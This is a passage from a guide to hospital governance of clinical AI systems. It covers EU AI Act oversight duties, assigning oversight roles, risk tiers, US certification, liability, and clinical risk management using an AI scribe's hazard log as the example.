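| Article 14(4)(d): override | The reporting radiologist records every disagreement with the software before signing | Monthly comparison of software results with signed reports; observed drill with night staff |
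| Article 14(4)(b): automation bias | Each radiologist reads 20 archived scans, five with wrong results, every six months | Pooled share of wrong results accepted; dates of follow-up sessions |
| Article 14(4)(e): halt in a safe state | The AI clinical lead or on-call deputy switches the system to data display only | Time-stamped switch log; one unannounced night drill a year |
| Article 27: impact assessment (Annex III only) | The project lead completes it before first use and notifies the authority | Completed template; proof of notification; dated updates |
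| Article 26(11): telling people about AI-assisted decisions (Annex III only) | Reception staff give each patient a short notice on arrival, or as soon as the patient can read it | Entry in the patient's record; quarterly check of 20 records |
| Article 50(1): chatbots and symptom checkers | The web team confirms before launch and after each update that the provider's AI notice is visible | Dated screenshots |
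| No general AI Act duty: diagnostic software in the background | The appointment letter explains in two sentences what the software does and who makes the decision; national law settles consent | Approved letter text; quarterly check of 20 letters |

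## Assigning oversight: roles, authority, training, time and liability

The procedures above give jobs to an AI lead, a clinical lead and an on-call deputy. A hospital has to decide who these people are, what each may do without asking anyone, and how many hours each gets for the work. The AI Act leaves nearly all of this open. It doesn't require an AI committee, which Dennstädt and colleagues class as best practice. Its literacy duty doesn't oblige anyone to appoint an AI officer either, according to *AI literacy*, a guidance page from the German regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur.

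### Who may decide what

Five roles cover most of a hospital's oversight needs. In a small hospital, one person can hold two of them, with an exception noted below.

| Post | Decides alone | Refers upwards |
|---|---|---|
| AI committee | Whether to buy, restrict or retire a system, and how closely to watch it | High residual risk, to the hospital board |
| Clinical owner, one per system | Local rules for use, suspension, restart after a minor fault | Restart after harm to a patient, to the committee |
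| Clinical safety officer | Whether the evidence is good enough for the system to go live | Disputes with the owner, to the medical director |
| Frontline clinician | Whether to follow or override the output for this patient | Any fault that recurs, to the owner |
| Night site manager | Immediate suspension on listed triggers | Restart, to the owner |

The committee can be an existing one. In September 2025 the Joint Commission, the main American hospital accreditor, published *The Responsible Use of AI in Healthcare (RUAIH)* with the Coalition for Health AI, an alliance of health systems, technology companies and patient groups. The guidance recommends a formal governance structure, though not necessarily a separate team, led by someone with technical expertise and reporting regularly to the board. In Dennstädt and colleagues' hypothetical cancer centre, the committee includes the chief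 oncologist, a data scientist, a lawyer and a patient advocate. It sends the board a quarterly dashboard of performance, override rates and near misses. A committee of this size, unlike one of 25, can meet at short notice when a supplier announces an update.

The clinical owner should be a senior clinician who works in the department that uses the system. The obvious candidate is often the consultant who campaigned to buy it. She will know it best but may be the slowest to accept that it has failed, so somebody else should decide whether to restart it after a patient comes to harm.

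In England, DCB0160 requires the hospital to have a clinical safety officer, a registered clinician trained in clinical risk management, who maintains the hazard log. The AI Act creates no such post, but a French or German hospital could give the work to its patient safety lead. Even in a small hospital, the owner and the safety officer should be different people so that nobody approves their own work.

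The night oversight role is the easiest to leave unfilled. If a deterioration alert that normally fires four times an hour across the hospital fires 40 times in 30 minutes at two in the morning, the consultant who understands the system is asleep at home. The site manager is in the building but has probably never opened the settings page. It makes sense to let the site manager suspend the system on a listed trigger, such as five times the usual alert rate, without diagnosing the fault. If the suspension is a mistake, the hospital loses a few hours of alerts, which is tolerable as long as the nurses still do their ordinary observation rounds.

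### The inventory and the tiers

No committee can watch every AI system equally closely, and many hospitals would struggle to list the ones they have. AI comes built into electronic health records, scanners and scheduling software, as well as in products sold as AI. A hospital can't assign overseers to systems it doesn't know about, so it needs an inventory. No article of the AI Act requires a deployer to keep one, although Dennstädt and colleagues mark it as mandatory under the Act. Each entry needs at least the version, the supplier, the intended purpose, the wards that use it, the legal class, the date of first sale and the clinical owner.

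The hospital then sorts its list of AI tools into risk tiers. The Joint Commission and the Coalition for Health AI (CHAI) suggest starting with how close the tool is to decisions about patients and what could go wrong if it performs badly. The resulting tier won't always match the tool's legal class. An AI scribe may fall outside device law, but it can put a wrong dose in the notes, so it belongs in a higher tier than a product the law classes as high-risk but the hospital uses only for research.

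Tiers save a great deal of time. Take a hospital with 40 systems, with illustrative figures for the work:

| Tier | Systems | Review | Hours per review | Hours a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: drives or strongly shapes treatment | 6 | Monthly | 4 | 288 |
| B: informs care, with other evidence to hand | 14 | Quarterly | 3 | 168 |
| C: administrative | 20 | Yearly | 1 | 20 |

That comes to 476 hours, or a little under a third of a full-time post. Giving all 40 systems the tier A review would take 1,920 hours, more than one person works in a year. The usual failure is not revisiting the tier. A tool first listed as a scheduling aid can later be used to decide who gets an urgent appointment, so a change of use, a major update or an incident should each prompt a new decision about the tier.

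Reviews before purchase take longer, and few hospitals have published figures. Stanford Health Care is a partial exception. In 2024 Alison Callahan and colleagues described its assessment process, which combines an ethical review, simulations of the tool's usefulness, financial projections and a monitoring plan. Only two of the six tools they reported on had moved on to planning and implementation, so approval is not automatic. But six is a small number for a large academic centre, and the assessments relied on data scientists, whom most hospitals don't employ.

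### The American guidance and certificate

American hospitals have no federal equivalent of Article 26, and private bodies have tried to fill the gap. The September 2025 guidance set out seven elements, including governance, monitoring, bias assessment and training. In May 2026 CHAI published governance playbooks on eight topics, from AI policy to managing suppliers. More than 150 people working on health AI contributed to them, according to the trade magazine 24x7. In June the Joint Commission launched a voluntary certificate based on the playbooks.

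The Joint Commission's certification covers the organisation and does not validate any AI product, according to Healthcare Innovation's *CHAI Releases AI Governance Playbooks; Joint Commission Launches Certification*. A certified hospital can therefore still be running a poor sepsis model. The news site Healthcare Dive reports that hospitals pay a fee that depends on their type and size.

By late August 2026, the only announced holder of the Joint Commission's AI certification was Hackensack Meridian Health, a New Jersey network with 18 hospitals. Its chief digital officer, Joel Klein, described the assessment in Digital Health Insights' *Hackensack Meridian earns first Joint Commission AI certification* (2026). The assessor picked a tool from the inventory and asked to see everything connected with it: the supplier's contract, the data the hospital had used to evaluate it, how it was introduced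 and the reasons for its risk rating. The assessor then asked users whether they followed the tool slavishly, ignored it or didn't know it existed. An emergency nurse said she treated its output as one more data point, like a white cell count.

This method, which the Joint Commission calls a tracer, is worth copying even in hospitals without a certificate. A safety officer can pick one system a quarter, ask for its file and talk to three people on a night shift. This tests whether practice on the ward matches the paperwork, which a review of policies alone can't do. It doesn't measure whether patients are safer, and no one has yet compared certified hospitals with others.

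Healthcare Dive reports that the certification took three weeks, but Hackensack Meridian had been using its governance framework for four years. A hospital starting from nothing should plan around those four years. CHAI's chief executive said that many member health systems were preparing to apply. Jeffries (2026), in *ACR launches world’s 1st AI accreditation program for radiology facilities*, reports that the American College of Radiology will begin a separate scheme for radiology departments with ten pilot sites in 2027.

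The American guidance is broader than the AI Act but weaker, since a hospital that ignores it pays no fine. It covers billing and scheduling tools, and it asks hospitals to check for bias and test on local data where they can, neither of which Article 26 expressly requires. It also makes outside reporting of AI safety events voluntary and confidential, whereas a European hospital, even one that has earned such a certificate, will have to suspend a system that presents a risk and tell the authorities.

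Some of the guidance is worded as loosely as any statute. It says hospitals should tell patients about AI "when appropriate" and obtain consent "where and when relevant". *New Guidance on Responsible Use of AI*, a commentary by the legal scholars Palmieri, Robertson and Cohen, points out that the hard questions are what counts as "appropriate" and "relevant". A hospital that adopts the guidance has to ask the same six questions about it as about a legal clause.

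### Making "competence, training and authority" testable

The AI Act sets two standards for staff, and hospitals tend to treat them as one. The general standard is the duty of AI literacy in Article 4, which the Omnibus softened. The European Union said it made the change partly because the stricter version burdened smaller organisations. The duty covers hospitals' own staff and others who operate AI on their behalf. Hospitals must consider what those people already know and the patients concerned, but they do not have to buy certified courses.

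They should still keep records of the training. The Bundesnetzagentur recommends noting its type, content and length, and who took part. It also warns that poor AI literacy can count as a breach of a duty of care, especially if someone is harmed. The words "on their behalf" matter in hospitals because agency nurses and locum doctors fill many night shifts, and a training programme that covers only permanent employees leaves them out.

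Article 26 sets a stricter standard for the people who oversee high-risk systems. Each key term in that standard needs a pass-or-fail test.

| Word in Article 26 | What hospitals tend to keep on file | A better test |
|---|---|---|
| Competence | Job titles and qualifications | The overseer reads five sample outputs correctly and names two situations in which the instructions rule out the system |
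| Training | E-learning certificates | The AI lead compares last month's rota with the training list |
| Authority | A sentence in a policy | The overseer suspends a test copy of the system with her own login, without phoning anyone |
| Support | An email address for questions | The rota shows protected hours, and a test call at night reaches the owner or a deputy within ten minutes |

Comparing the rota with the training list takes an hour and will probably show which groups of staff the training has missed. Suppose 62 nurses worked nights on the wards with the deterioration alert last month, nine of them from agencies, and 55 appear on the training list. If six of the seven who don't appear are agency nurses, another reminder to permanent staff would reach only one of them. The hospital needs a ten-minute briefing that agency nurses complete before their first shift, or a rule that an untrained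 nurse passes every alert to a trained colleague.

Staff also need to know about the oversight arrangements. In a report by the publisher Wolters Kluwer, cited by Healthcare Dive, only 27% of clinicians said they knew how their organisation was handling AI governance. A hospital can check its own staff's awareness by asking 20 people on shift whether they know who is allowed to switch the system off. If only five know, that authority has little effect in practice.

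The business case should include the cost of training. A 45-minute session for 240 nurses takes 180 hours of nursing time, in addition to the time they will spend reviewing alerts.

### The arithmetic of checking

The checking itself takes more staff time. If a system produces 300 outputs a day and a clinician spends two minutes on each, the hospital needs ten staff hours a day, or 70 hours over a seven-day week. That is nearly two full-time posts at 37.5 hours a week, or about 2.3 if a fifth of paid time goes to leave, sickness and training.

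If a hospital's protocol requires the check but sets aside no staff time for it, clinicians have to fit it into whatever time they can spare. If they can spare three hours a day between them for 300 outputs, each output gets 36 seconds. Nobody has decided that 36 seconds is enough, and the time limit won't be visible in the override log.

Average workload also doesn't show the busy hours. If 45 of the 300 outputs arrive between ten and eleven in the morning, one clinician has 90 minutes of checking to do in an hour. The clinician will either fall behind or speed up, and the protocol should specify which. Falling behind is dangerous when the output is a flag of suspected bleeding but hardly matters when it is a draft clinic letter.

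The calculation should count only the extra time. Radiologists who read 300 chest X-rays a day would read them without the software too, so if comparing their reading with its result adds 20 seconds per X-ray, the extra work is 100 minutes a day. An alert about a patient nobody was planning to see adds the full two minutes, plus the walk to the bedside. The two-minute figure is a guess until somebody times about 30 real checks, including some at night.

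If clinicians don't have enough time to check every output, the hospital can add staff, reduce the number of outputs, check only some of them, or decline to use the system. Selective checking is lawful under the AI Act if the provider's instructions permit it, because the Act doesn't require a clinician to review every output. The hospital shouldn't keep a protocol that promises a full check when the ward doesn't have time to do one.

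### What a small hospital can do

All this requires staff whom many hospitals don't have. In the European Commission's *Study on the deployment of AI in healthcare* (2025), cited by Dennstädt and colleagues, 26% of hospital representatives felt ready for the AI Act. The study was completed in May 2025, before the Omnibus moved the deadlines, so hospitals now have more time than those respondents expected. The supply of specialists is growing too. Nearly half of EU member states have created dedicated professional roles for AI and data science in health, according to a World Health Organization review covered by NDTV, though that doesn't mean any particular hospital has filled such a role.

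Nearly two-thirds of US hospitals have fewer than 100 beds, and Palmieri and colleagues doubt that many of them could carry out an independent bias audit. They cite research in which 61% of hospitals using AI had tested its accuracy locally and only 44% had used their own data to look for bias. They conclude that the guidance may be aspirational for many hospitals.

Joint Commission leaders told Olsen (2026), in *Can certification help solve healthcare's AI governance gap?*, that they intend the certificate to work for small rural clinics as well as large health systems. The guidance allows a small hospital to use its existing quality committee, take monitoring tools from the supplier and check administrative systems only occasionally. Small hospitals can also share staff. If five 60-bed hospitals jointly employ one clinical safety officer, each gets the officer one day a week, which is enough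 to look after perhaps half a dozen AI systems. Responsibility for suspending a system at night is harder to share, because somebody has to know the ward, but it requires authority more than expertise.

Palmieri and colleagues make a more basic objection, that thousands of hospitals shouldn't all repeat the same evaluation. Hospitals rely on state licensing boards rather than examining every doctor from scratch, but no such board exists for AI. CHAI proposed a network of private laboratories to do the evaluations. The Trump administration opposed the idea, and critics feared that a coalition with so many industry members would entrench the dominant suppliers.

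The objection is right about much of the work, since one competent body could check a supplier's validation study for everyone. But local supervision is still needed, just as a hospital still supervises a licensed surgeon and notices if her patients do badly. A central laboratory can't know, for example, that one hospital's night staff leave the breathing rate blank. A small hospital should therefore buy fewer systems, prefer those that similar hospitals have already tested and published on, and spend its limited hours checking local conditions. It should wait to adopt a tier A system if it can't staff even those local checks.

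### Who answers when the system is wrong

A doctor who follows a wrong output may have to defend a decision that she had no way to check. The hospital is often barely more able to check it, since it normally receives the instructions for use but not the technical file. *Beyond Algorithmic Oversight* (Omeljančiuk, Peičius and colleagues, 2026) calls this a responsibility gap, because when clinicians rely on opaque algorithms, it becomes unclear whether they or the developers are responsible for the result. Someone is usually legally liable, but who that is depends on the country.

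In the European Union, the revised Product Liability Directive covers products placed on the market after 9 December 2026 and expressly treats software, including AI, as a product. An injured patient must show that the product was defective and caused the damage, but not that the manufacturer was careless. Courts can order the manufacturer to disclose evidence, and if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, they can presume a defect or a causal link that the patient has shown to be likely. A hospital's mistake doesn't reduce what the manufacturer owes the patient, although the manufacturer may seek a contribution from the hospital. A hospital that substantially modifies the software outside the manufacturer's control can become liable as a manufacturer.

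The directive leaves claims against doctors and hospitals to national law, under which liability still mostly depends on negligence. Separately, the AI Act allows fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover for breaches of the high-risk duties, imposed on the organisation that held the duty. Member states decide to what extent public bodies can be fined.

In England, an NHS trust is liable for its employees' negligence, and a state-run scheme, the Clinical Negligence Scheme for Trusts, pays the compensation. A nurse who accepts a wrong score is therefore unlikely to pay damages herself, but her professional regulator can still investigate her. Shifting the cost to the supplier is harder than in the EU, because the product liability statute dates from 1987 and may not cover stand-alone software. Browne Jacobson's *AI in healthcare* reports that the National Commission's call for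 evidence drew 761 responses, and that between 77% and 88% of respondents in every group called the legal framework insufficient or said it had significant gaps. The law firm also reported in September 2026 that a taskforce chaired by one of England's most senior judges would soon publish a statement on liability for AI harms. The taskforce had already confirmed that an AI system has no legal personality, so a patient can't sue the software.

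American courts ask whether the doctor and the hospital took reasonable care, and they use guidance from reputable bodies to help decide what was reasonable. Palmieri and colleagues expect the Joint Commission's AI guidance to affect negligence cases, even though it was not a condition of accreditation when they wrote. A doctor could cite it to argue that testing and monitoring the AI was the hospital's job. Courts might hold a small hospital to a standard it couldn't afford to meet, though they may take its resources into account.

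American cases can also reach a jury, and experiments suggest that jurors hold disagreement with AI against the doctor. In 2021 Kevin Tobia, Aileen Nielsen and Alexander Stremitzer gave 2,000 American adults cases in which a doctor accepted or rejected AI advice and the patient came to harm. Participants judged doctors who accepted advice to give standard care more favorably than those who rejected it. Rejecting advice to give unusual care did not similarly protect doctors. In 2025 Michael Bernstein and colleagues described to mock jurors a radiologist who had missed a brain bleed. About 73% sided with the patient if AI software had flagged the bleed, compared with 50% if it had missed the bleed too.

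These were short written cases, without lawyers, expert witnesses or jury deliberation. They tested jurors rather than doctors, so they are stronger evidence that doctors have an incentive to accept the software's flags than that doctors act on it. A radiologist who wrongly overrides a flag leaves a signed record of having rejected the right answer. If she accepts a false flag, the patient has an unnecessary scan and hardly anyone complains. If a department sees 12 false flags a week and its radiologists order another scan for half of them to be safe, that adds 312 scans a year. Those six disagreements a week would also be missing from the override log, which would make the software look more accurate than it is.

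Hospitals sometimes respond by making the override rule vaguer, so that nobody can break it. This protects the hospital's policy but leaves the clinician with nothing to cite in her defence. A clear protocol helps her more if it assigns the choice of system, the testing and the staffing to named people, and asks her only for a reasonable judgement with a recorded reason. A lawyer then has to challenge that judgement on what she knew at the time. The recorded reason matters whether she follows the tool or not. Omeljančiuk and colleagues, who firmly defend clinical authority, accept that a doctor also needs a justification for declining to use a tool proven to reduce errors.

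The hospital should also record how often its AI's flags are false. In Bernstein and colleagues' experiment, jurors were more lenient towards the radiologist when they learned how often such flags were wrong. A department that can show, for example, that 60% of its flags were false that year has better evidence for its radiologist than a statement about professional judgement. It also helps if managers promise in writing not to use override counts in appraisals, except in cases of recklessness, because otherwise staff will reduce the count by accepting the AI's output when they should override it.

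Clear duties protect staff only if the hospital can carry them out. A claimant's lawyer can obtain the protocol and the rota as easily as the override log. If the protocol requires two minutes for each of 300 daily outputs, staff need ten hours to review them. If the rota provides only three, the hospital's own records show that it has failed to follow its protocol every day since the system went live. The clinician on duty then has a good explanation for missing an output.

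## Finding hazards and choosing controls, with an AI scribe as the example

Explaining why an error was missed doesn't help the patient, so a hospital also needs to reduce the number of errors that reach the clinician. The method for doing this is clinical risk management, which is described in ISO 14971, an international standard for makers of medical devices, and DCB0160, the English standard for organisations that deploy health IT.

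An AI scribe, which listens to a consultation and drafts the note, is a good example because its mistakes are easy to picture. Some scribes fall outside medical device regulation. In England, the main formal safety process for these products may be the work done under DCB0160 and its companion standard for suppliers, DCB0129.

### From hazard to harm

ISO's *Medical devices* (2019), the third edition of ISO 14971, defines a hazard as a potential source of harm and a hazardous situation as a circumstance that exposes people to a hazard. Harm is the injury, and risk combines the probability of harm with its severity.

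Suppose a patient mentions in passing that penicillin once made her throat swell, and the scribe leaves this out of the note. The incomplete note is the hazard. The hazardous situation arises only when a doctor treating her for a chest infection relies on that note, and the harm is the allergic reaction that could follow.

Separating these steps makes it possible to estimate the risk. As an illustration, suppose a hospital uses the scribe for 400 notes a day, or 100,000 in a year of 250 working days. In 1,000 of those consultations, the patient mentions a drug allergy that is missing from the record. The scribe omits 5% of these allergies, leaving 50 incomplete notes. In a tenth of those cases, a doctor relying on the note later prescribes the drug, and one in ten of the patients who receive it has a serious reaction. The hospital can then expect one serious reaction every two years. It can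 act at any point in this chain, either by making omissions rarer or by stopping doctors from relying on the note when they prescribe. A team that logs the hazard only as "missed allergy" will probably consider only the first option.

NHS bodies usually rate severity in five categories, from minor to catastrophic, and likelihood in five, from very low to very high. A grid combines the two ratings into a score from 1 to 5. A score of 4 or 5 is unacceptable, and the hospital must eliminate or control the hazard. A score of 3 is undesirable, and the hospital should try to reduce the risk.

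The likelihood categories are vague. In the NHS's *111 Referral Standard*, a safety case for referrals from the telephone advice line, "medium" means only "possible", and "low" means that something could happen but usually won't. The score therefore depends on whether the hospital judges likelihood per consultation or per year. One serious reaction every two years is one in 200,000 consultations, which would be rated very low, and the usual grid then gives the allergy hazard a score of 2. Over a year, the same reaction is "possible", and the score is 3. It is better to judge likelihood over a year across the whole hospital, because a rate per consultation makes the same number of reactions look like a smaller hazard in a busier hospital.

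### What the supplier hands over and what the hospital adds

Under DCB0129, the supplier carries out this process for the product in general. *DCB Standards vs ISO 14971* (Shahidipour, 2026) explains that the supplier must share the resulting safety case report with the hospital. Under ISO 14971, by contrast, the manufacturer can keep its risk file private and need only disclose the residual risks, in the manual or on the label. A German hospital that wants more information than this should ask for it in the contract.

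The supplier's report also includes transferred controls, which are measures the supplier relies on the hospital to carry out. For a scribe, these will almost certainly include a clinician reviewing every note. A manager who skims the report may conclude that the product is safe, when the supplier has argued only that it is safe if the hospital's staff carry out these controls.

The hospital then adds the hazards that the supplier couldn't know about. For example, two clinics may share a room divided by a curtain, so the microphone picks up the wrong patient. A third of consultations may go through an interpreter, or the allergy list in the record may be years out of date. The simplest way to find such hazards is for a doctor, a nurse, a receptionist and an IT engineer to spend two hours walking through one consultation together, asking at each step what would happen if it failed, came late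 or involved the wrong person. NHS England's *Guidance on the use of AI-enabled ambient scribing products* (version 3, 29 July 2026) offers some prompts for this exercise, such as the risk that a scribe records a patient's hypothetical remark as a confirmed diagnosis.

The English standard DCB0160 covers only risks to patients, whereas ISO 14971 also covers risks to users and property. If using a scribe gave doctors headaches, that would belong in an ISO 14971 risk file, but it would belong in a DCB0160 hazard log only if the headaches made doctors careless in ways that could harm patients.

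### How often scribes make mistakes

To rate likelihood, the team needs error rates, and some of the most useful come from *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI* (Taylor, Jost and colleagues, 2026). In that study, 31 doctors at the University of California, Davis used a scribe for 7,545 notes over two months in 2024 and rated 356 of the drafts. They found omissions in 18% of those drafts, hallucinations (invented statements) in 11.5%, and real but inaccurate or misattributed information in 9.3%. In 19 drafts, or 5.3%, an error could have caused serious harm if nobody had corrected it. One draft told the patient to start aspirin for ankle pain, though the doctor had not proposed it. Another left out a CT scan that the doctor had discussed.

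With only 19 such drafts, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 3% to 8%. The doctors were volunteers who rated notes of their own consultations, typically about four hours later. They could report an omission only if they remembered what was missing, so the 18% may be too low. The product dates from 2024, and newer ones may do better. Still, *Evaluating the Usability, Technical Performance, and Accuracy of Artificial Intelligence Scribes*, which compared six products for primary care, found omissions with all six.

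Suppliers may quote lower figures. *Beyond human ears*, a commentary on the risks of scribes, cites hallucination rates of around 1–3% but notes that some studies count only factual inaccuracies while others include omissions and clinical inconsistencies. A hospital can't compare a supplier's 1% with the 11.5% at Davis until it knows which errors each figure includes.

Plausible errors can be more dangerous than strange ones. *Transforming Cardiology with AI* describes a clinic where the scribe turned the stomach drug pantoprazole into "plantenzorg", Dutch for plant care. Any doctor would notice that. The same clinic found the line "Advice: continue chemotherapy" in a draft cardiology note after a patient had talked about a history of cancer. Because that line is grammatical and medically plausible, a tired doctor could easily sign the note without correcting it.

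*Feasibility of Tailoring Artificial Intelligence–Assisted Ambient Scribes for Intensive Care Unit Rounds* points out that doctors' own notes have gaps too. A hospital should therefore rate a sample of typed notes in the same way before blaming the scribe for all its omissions.

Data on editing give some idea of how closely clinicians read the drafts. Across the 960 Davis notes for which the supplier could provide figures, doctors changed a median of 9% of the words and left 14.9% of the notes unedited. Individual doctors changed between 1.9% and 69.3% of the words on average. An unedited draft may have needed no changes, since about two-thirds of the rated drafts had no reported faults, but it would still be worth asking the doctor who averaged 1.9% how they check their notes.

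When clinicians edit AI-drafted notes, they mostly change substance rather than style. Guo, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *What do clinicians edit in ambient AI-drafted clinical documentation?*, compared drafts with final text in 200 notes by 73 clinicians at the University of California, Irvine. They divided the changes into 713 units, of which 40% involved tests, procedures or other orders, 30.3% symptoms and 27.3% medication. One clinician replaced "one pump" of an epilepsy drug with 500 mg. The study sampled only notes that clinicians had edited, so its figures can't show how many errors went uncorrected. Some edits also added detail that nobody had said aloud, so not every edit corrected an error by the scribe.

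### Ranking the controls

ISO 14971 ranks controls by strength. *Risk control in the third edition of ISO 14971*, a summary from the British standards body BSI, puts inherently safe design first, because it makes the hazardous situation impossible. Protective measures such as barriers and alarms come second, and warnings, instructions and training come last.

A hospital can't redesign a scribe, but it can choose which one to buy and how to configure it. It can buy one that opens only from inside a patient's record, so no one has to paste notes across. It can also switch the scribe off for the parts of the note where errors matter most. *Clinicians’ rationale for editing ambient AI–drafted clinical notes* reports that clinicians edit the assessment and plan most heavily, and that some use the scribe only for sections they consider reliable. A hospital could configure the scribe to draft only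 those sections.

"The clinician will check" is an instruction, so it belongs in the weakest group of controls. It works badly for omissions, the most common error at Davis, because the missing fact isn't on the page. It is also least reliable when the clinic is running late, and the record doesn't show when it has failed, because a signature looks the same whether or not the doctor read the note.

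BSI distinguishes between whether an organisation has put a control in place and whether the control reduces the risk. If the control is that doctors sign every note, a log of signatures shows whether they do. To learn whether signing reduces the risk, someone has to find out how many errors the signed notes still contain.

### A hazard log for the scribe

The log below covers four hazards. The ratings are illustrative and refer to a year across the whole hospital.

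| Hazard and cause | Score before | Controls, strongest first | Owner | Evidence that the controls work | Score after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Omitted allergy: the patient mentions it in passing and the summary drops it | Major, medium: 3 | Prescribing system checks a separate allergy list; software prompts the doctor if the transcript mentions an allergy missing from the list; doctors ask about allergies aloud | Chief pharmacist | 40 scripted consultations with an unlisted allergy; count of prompts | Major, low: 3 |
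| Invented finding: the template has an examination heading and the model fills it | Major, medium: 3 | Scribe can't write in the examination section; doctor types the findings; training on typical inventions | Clinical owner | 30 recordings with no examination; any finding in the draft is a failure | Major, very low: 2 |
| Wrong patient's record: the doctor pastes from a separate app, or leaves the recording on | Considerable, high: 3 | Scribe opens from and files to one record only; recording stops when that record closes; doctor confirms the name | IT lead | 20 attempts to misfile a test note; monthly count of notes that staff move or retract | Considerable, very low: 2 |
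| Poor performance with some accents: the training data had few such speakers | Considerable, high: 3 | No scribe where tests show too many errors; software marks uncertain words; staff learn to place the microphone | Outpatient manager | Omissions in 100 notes from each main language group | Considerable, low: 2 |

The clinical safety officer keeps this log but owns none of the controls.

The allergy hazard still scores 3 after the controls, although the risk is much lower. If the prompt catches 90% of the omissions, the hospital can expect one serious reaction every 20 years instead of one every two. The grid is too coarse to show this change, so the log should record the estimate beside the score. A named person must also accept the remaining risk. If further controls aren't practicable, ISO 14971 allows the manufacturer to weigh that risk against the benefits, and a hospital can do the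 same. The main benefit of a scribe is that it saves time. The Pharmaceutical Journal's *NHS urges sector to take advantage of AI scribes* reports a 51.7% reduction in documentation time from an NHS pilot involving nine London sites. If the benefit doesn't outweigh the risk, the hospital can limit where it uses the scribe, for example by excluding clinics where new allergies come up often.

The accent test counts all omissions because serious errors are too rare to compare. If 5% of notes in one language group and 10% in another contained a serious error, 100 notes from each would include about five and ten such notes, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Omissions in 18 notes versus 36 would be much less likely to be due to chance.

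Testing a scribe once per recording isn't enough either. Gigiu (2025) argues in *Embedding Explainable AI in NHS Clinical Safety* that the DCB standards assume predictable software, whereas an AI system may give different outputs for the same input. A scribe that drops a particular allergy from one draft in 20 will pass a single test 95% of the time. The hospital would need to run the same recording about 60 times to have a 95% chance of seeing the fault. Gigiu proposes adding evidence to the hazard log about how the model reached its output. This is still only a proposal, illustrated with a simulated sepsis system, and repeated runs are a more direct test for a scribe.

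### What a second control changes

If 2% of drafts contain a serious error at the same hospital, with its 400 notes a day, the scribe makes eight serious errors a day. If clinicians find 60% of them, about three a day stay in the record. These figures are also illustrative, and the 2% error rate is lower than the one at Davis.

| Controls | Serious errors left per day | Per year of 250 days |
|---|---|---|
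| None | 8 | 2,000 |
| Clinician's check finds 60% | 3.2 | 800 |
| Clinician's check finds only 30%, because clinics are overrunning | 5.6 | 1,400 |
| Check finds 60%, then software finds half of the rest | 1.6 | 400 |
| Design change halves the errors, then the same check and software | 0.8 | 200 |

The software in this example compares the drugs, doses and allergies in the signed note with the transcript. The calculation assumes that it finds half of the errors that clinicians miss, but a supplier is more likely to quote the share it finds of all errors. Software that finds four of the eight daily errors might find only those that clinicians would have caught anyway, which would leave 3.2 a day. If it finds the ones they miss, almost none remain. The hospital should therefore test the software on notes that clinicians have already checked and signed.

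Two controls work best together when they fail for different reasons. If the doctor reviewing the note forgets that the patient mentioned an allergy, comparing the note with the transcript can still reveal the omission. If the scribe misheard a drug name, the transcript contains the same error and the comparison won't catch it, but the doctor may remember what she prescribed. A second clinician who reads only the finished note adds less, because she wasn't in the room and can't tell what is missing.

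ISO 14971 also requires checking whether controls create new risks. If the software flags 15% of notes, clinicians have 60 flags a day to review. At 30 seconds each, that takes half an hour, which is manageable, but clinicians may start dismissing flags unread if most are false.

### What NHS England asks of hospitals

Version 3 of the scribe guidance follows the same process. NHS England asks the hospital to assign a clinical safety officer, complete the DCB0160 documents and a data protection impact assessment, and train staff. It also calls integration with the patient record essential, partly because this prevents notes from ending up in the wrong record. Users must review and approve outputs "prior to further actions". The hospital still has to define those actions, and a sensible list would include sending the GP letter, filing the clinical codes and placing any order, so that an unapproved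 draft triggers none of them.

The hospital should also collect and analyse its own monitoring data, independently of the manufacturer. In the Davis pilot, for example, the figures on editing came from the supplier, which could provide them for only 960 of 7,545 notes because of technical problems.

Pilots may last up to four months, and the safety requirements still apply during them. A hospital therefore needs its hazard log before the first pilot patient, although it can use the pilot to improve the estimates. The Davis method takes little enough time that other hospitals could copy it. Doctors took a median of 38 seconds to fill in the rating form, though most still rated fewer than the 20 notes requested.

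Hospitals still need to do this work when a supplier is listed in NHS England's registry of scribe suppliers. Suppliers certify themselves, and NHS England checks only that their submissions are complete. In their July letter to boards, NHS England and the MHRA also say that contracts should give the hospital rights to audit the supplier and manage changes, including the supplier's updates to the AI model.

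Hospitals must write much of this without help. Version 3 still gives "early 2026" as the date for template hazard logs and safety cases, although it was published after that. NHS England's *Adopting ambient scribing products in health and care settings* now schedules further support, including example hazard logs, for 2026 and 2027.

### How many hospitals do this

Few English hospitals can show that they follow this process for most of their software. *Digital Health Technology Compliance With Clinical Safety Standards* (Oskrochi, 2025) reports 204 replies to freedom of information requests sent to 239 NHS organisations, covering 14,747 deployments of digital tools. In the median hospital trust, only 24.5% of tools had both the supplier's safety case and the trust's own, which are needed to show that a tool meets the minimum requirements. Across all organisations, 70.1% of tools had no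 documented safety assessment of either kind.

The study covers all kinds of digital tools, so it doesn't show how AI products compare with the rest. The denominator is also uncertain. Some trusts reported three tools and others more than 1,000, and one respondent counted only its "five core" record systems. Shahidipour excludes software built into physical devices and stand-alone medical device software that isn't part of a health IT system, but it isn't clear that every trust made the same exclusions. Oskrochi treats the standards as strict legal requirements, but NHS England says organisations must currently "have regard to" them, so a missing document is not automatically a breach. Oskrochi also works as a paid clinical safety officer and has a stake in the subject. Even so, a trust that couldn't find a safety case when the law required it to answer probably doesn't use one from day to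 day.

Lack of staff is part of the explanation. A follow-up analysis, covered in BMJ Group's *Due to lack of safety architecture to support envisaged digital transformation*, found that trusts had an average of 1.3 full-time equivalent safety officers, and that their actual capacity was lower because most had other duties. Trusts in the original study reported an average of 107 tools each. If a full-time post provides 1,650 working hours a year, these averages leave about 20 hours a year per tool for everything from the first hazard workshop to the review after each update. The researchers also blamed poor understanding of the standards, weak governance and ineffective assurance processes.

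### The paperwork objection

A trust could raise its score to 100% by copying documents without making its patients any safer. Oskrochi concedes much of this. Some organisations barely adapt a template, copy another trust's entire safety case, or fail to update their own after the system changes. The standards don't define a good safety case or provide a way to audit one, and safety officers typically qualify after 9 to 12 hours of training. An officer with 20 hours per tool may reasonably question whether to spend that time writing a document or working in the clinic.

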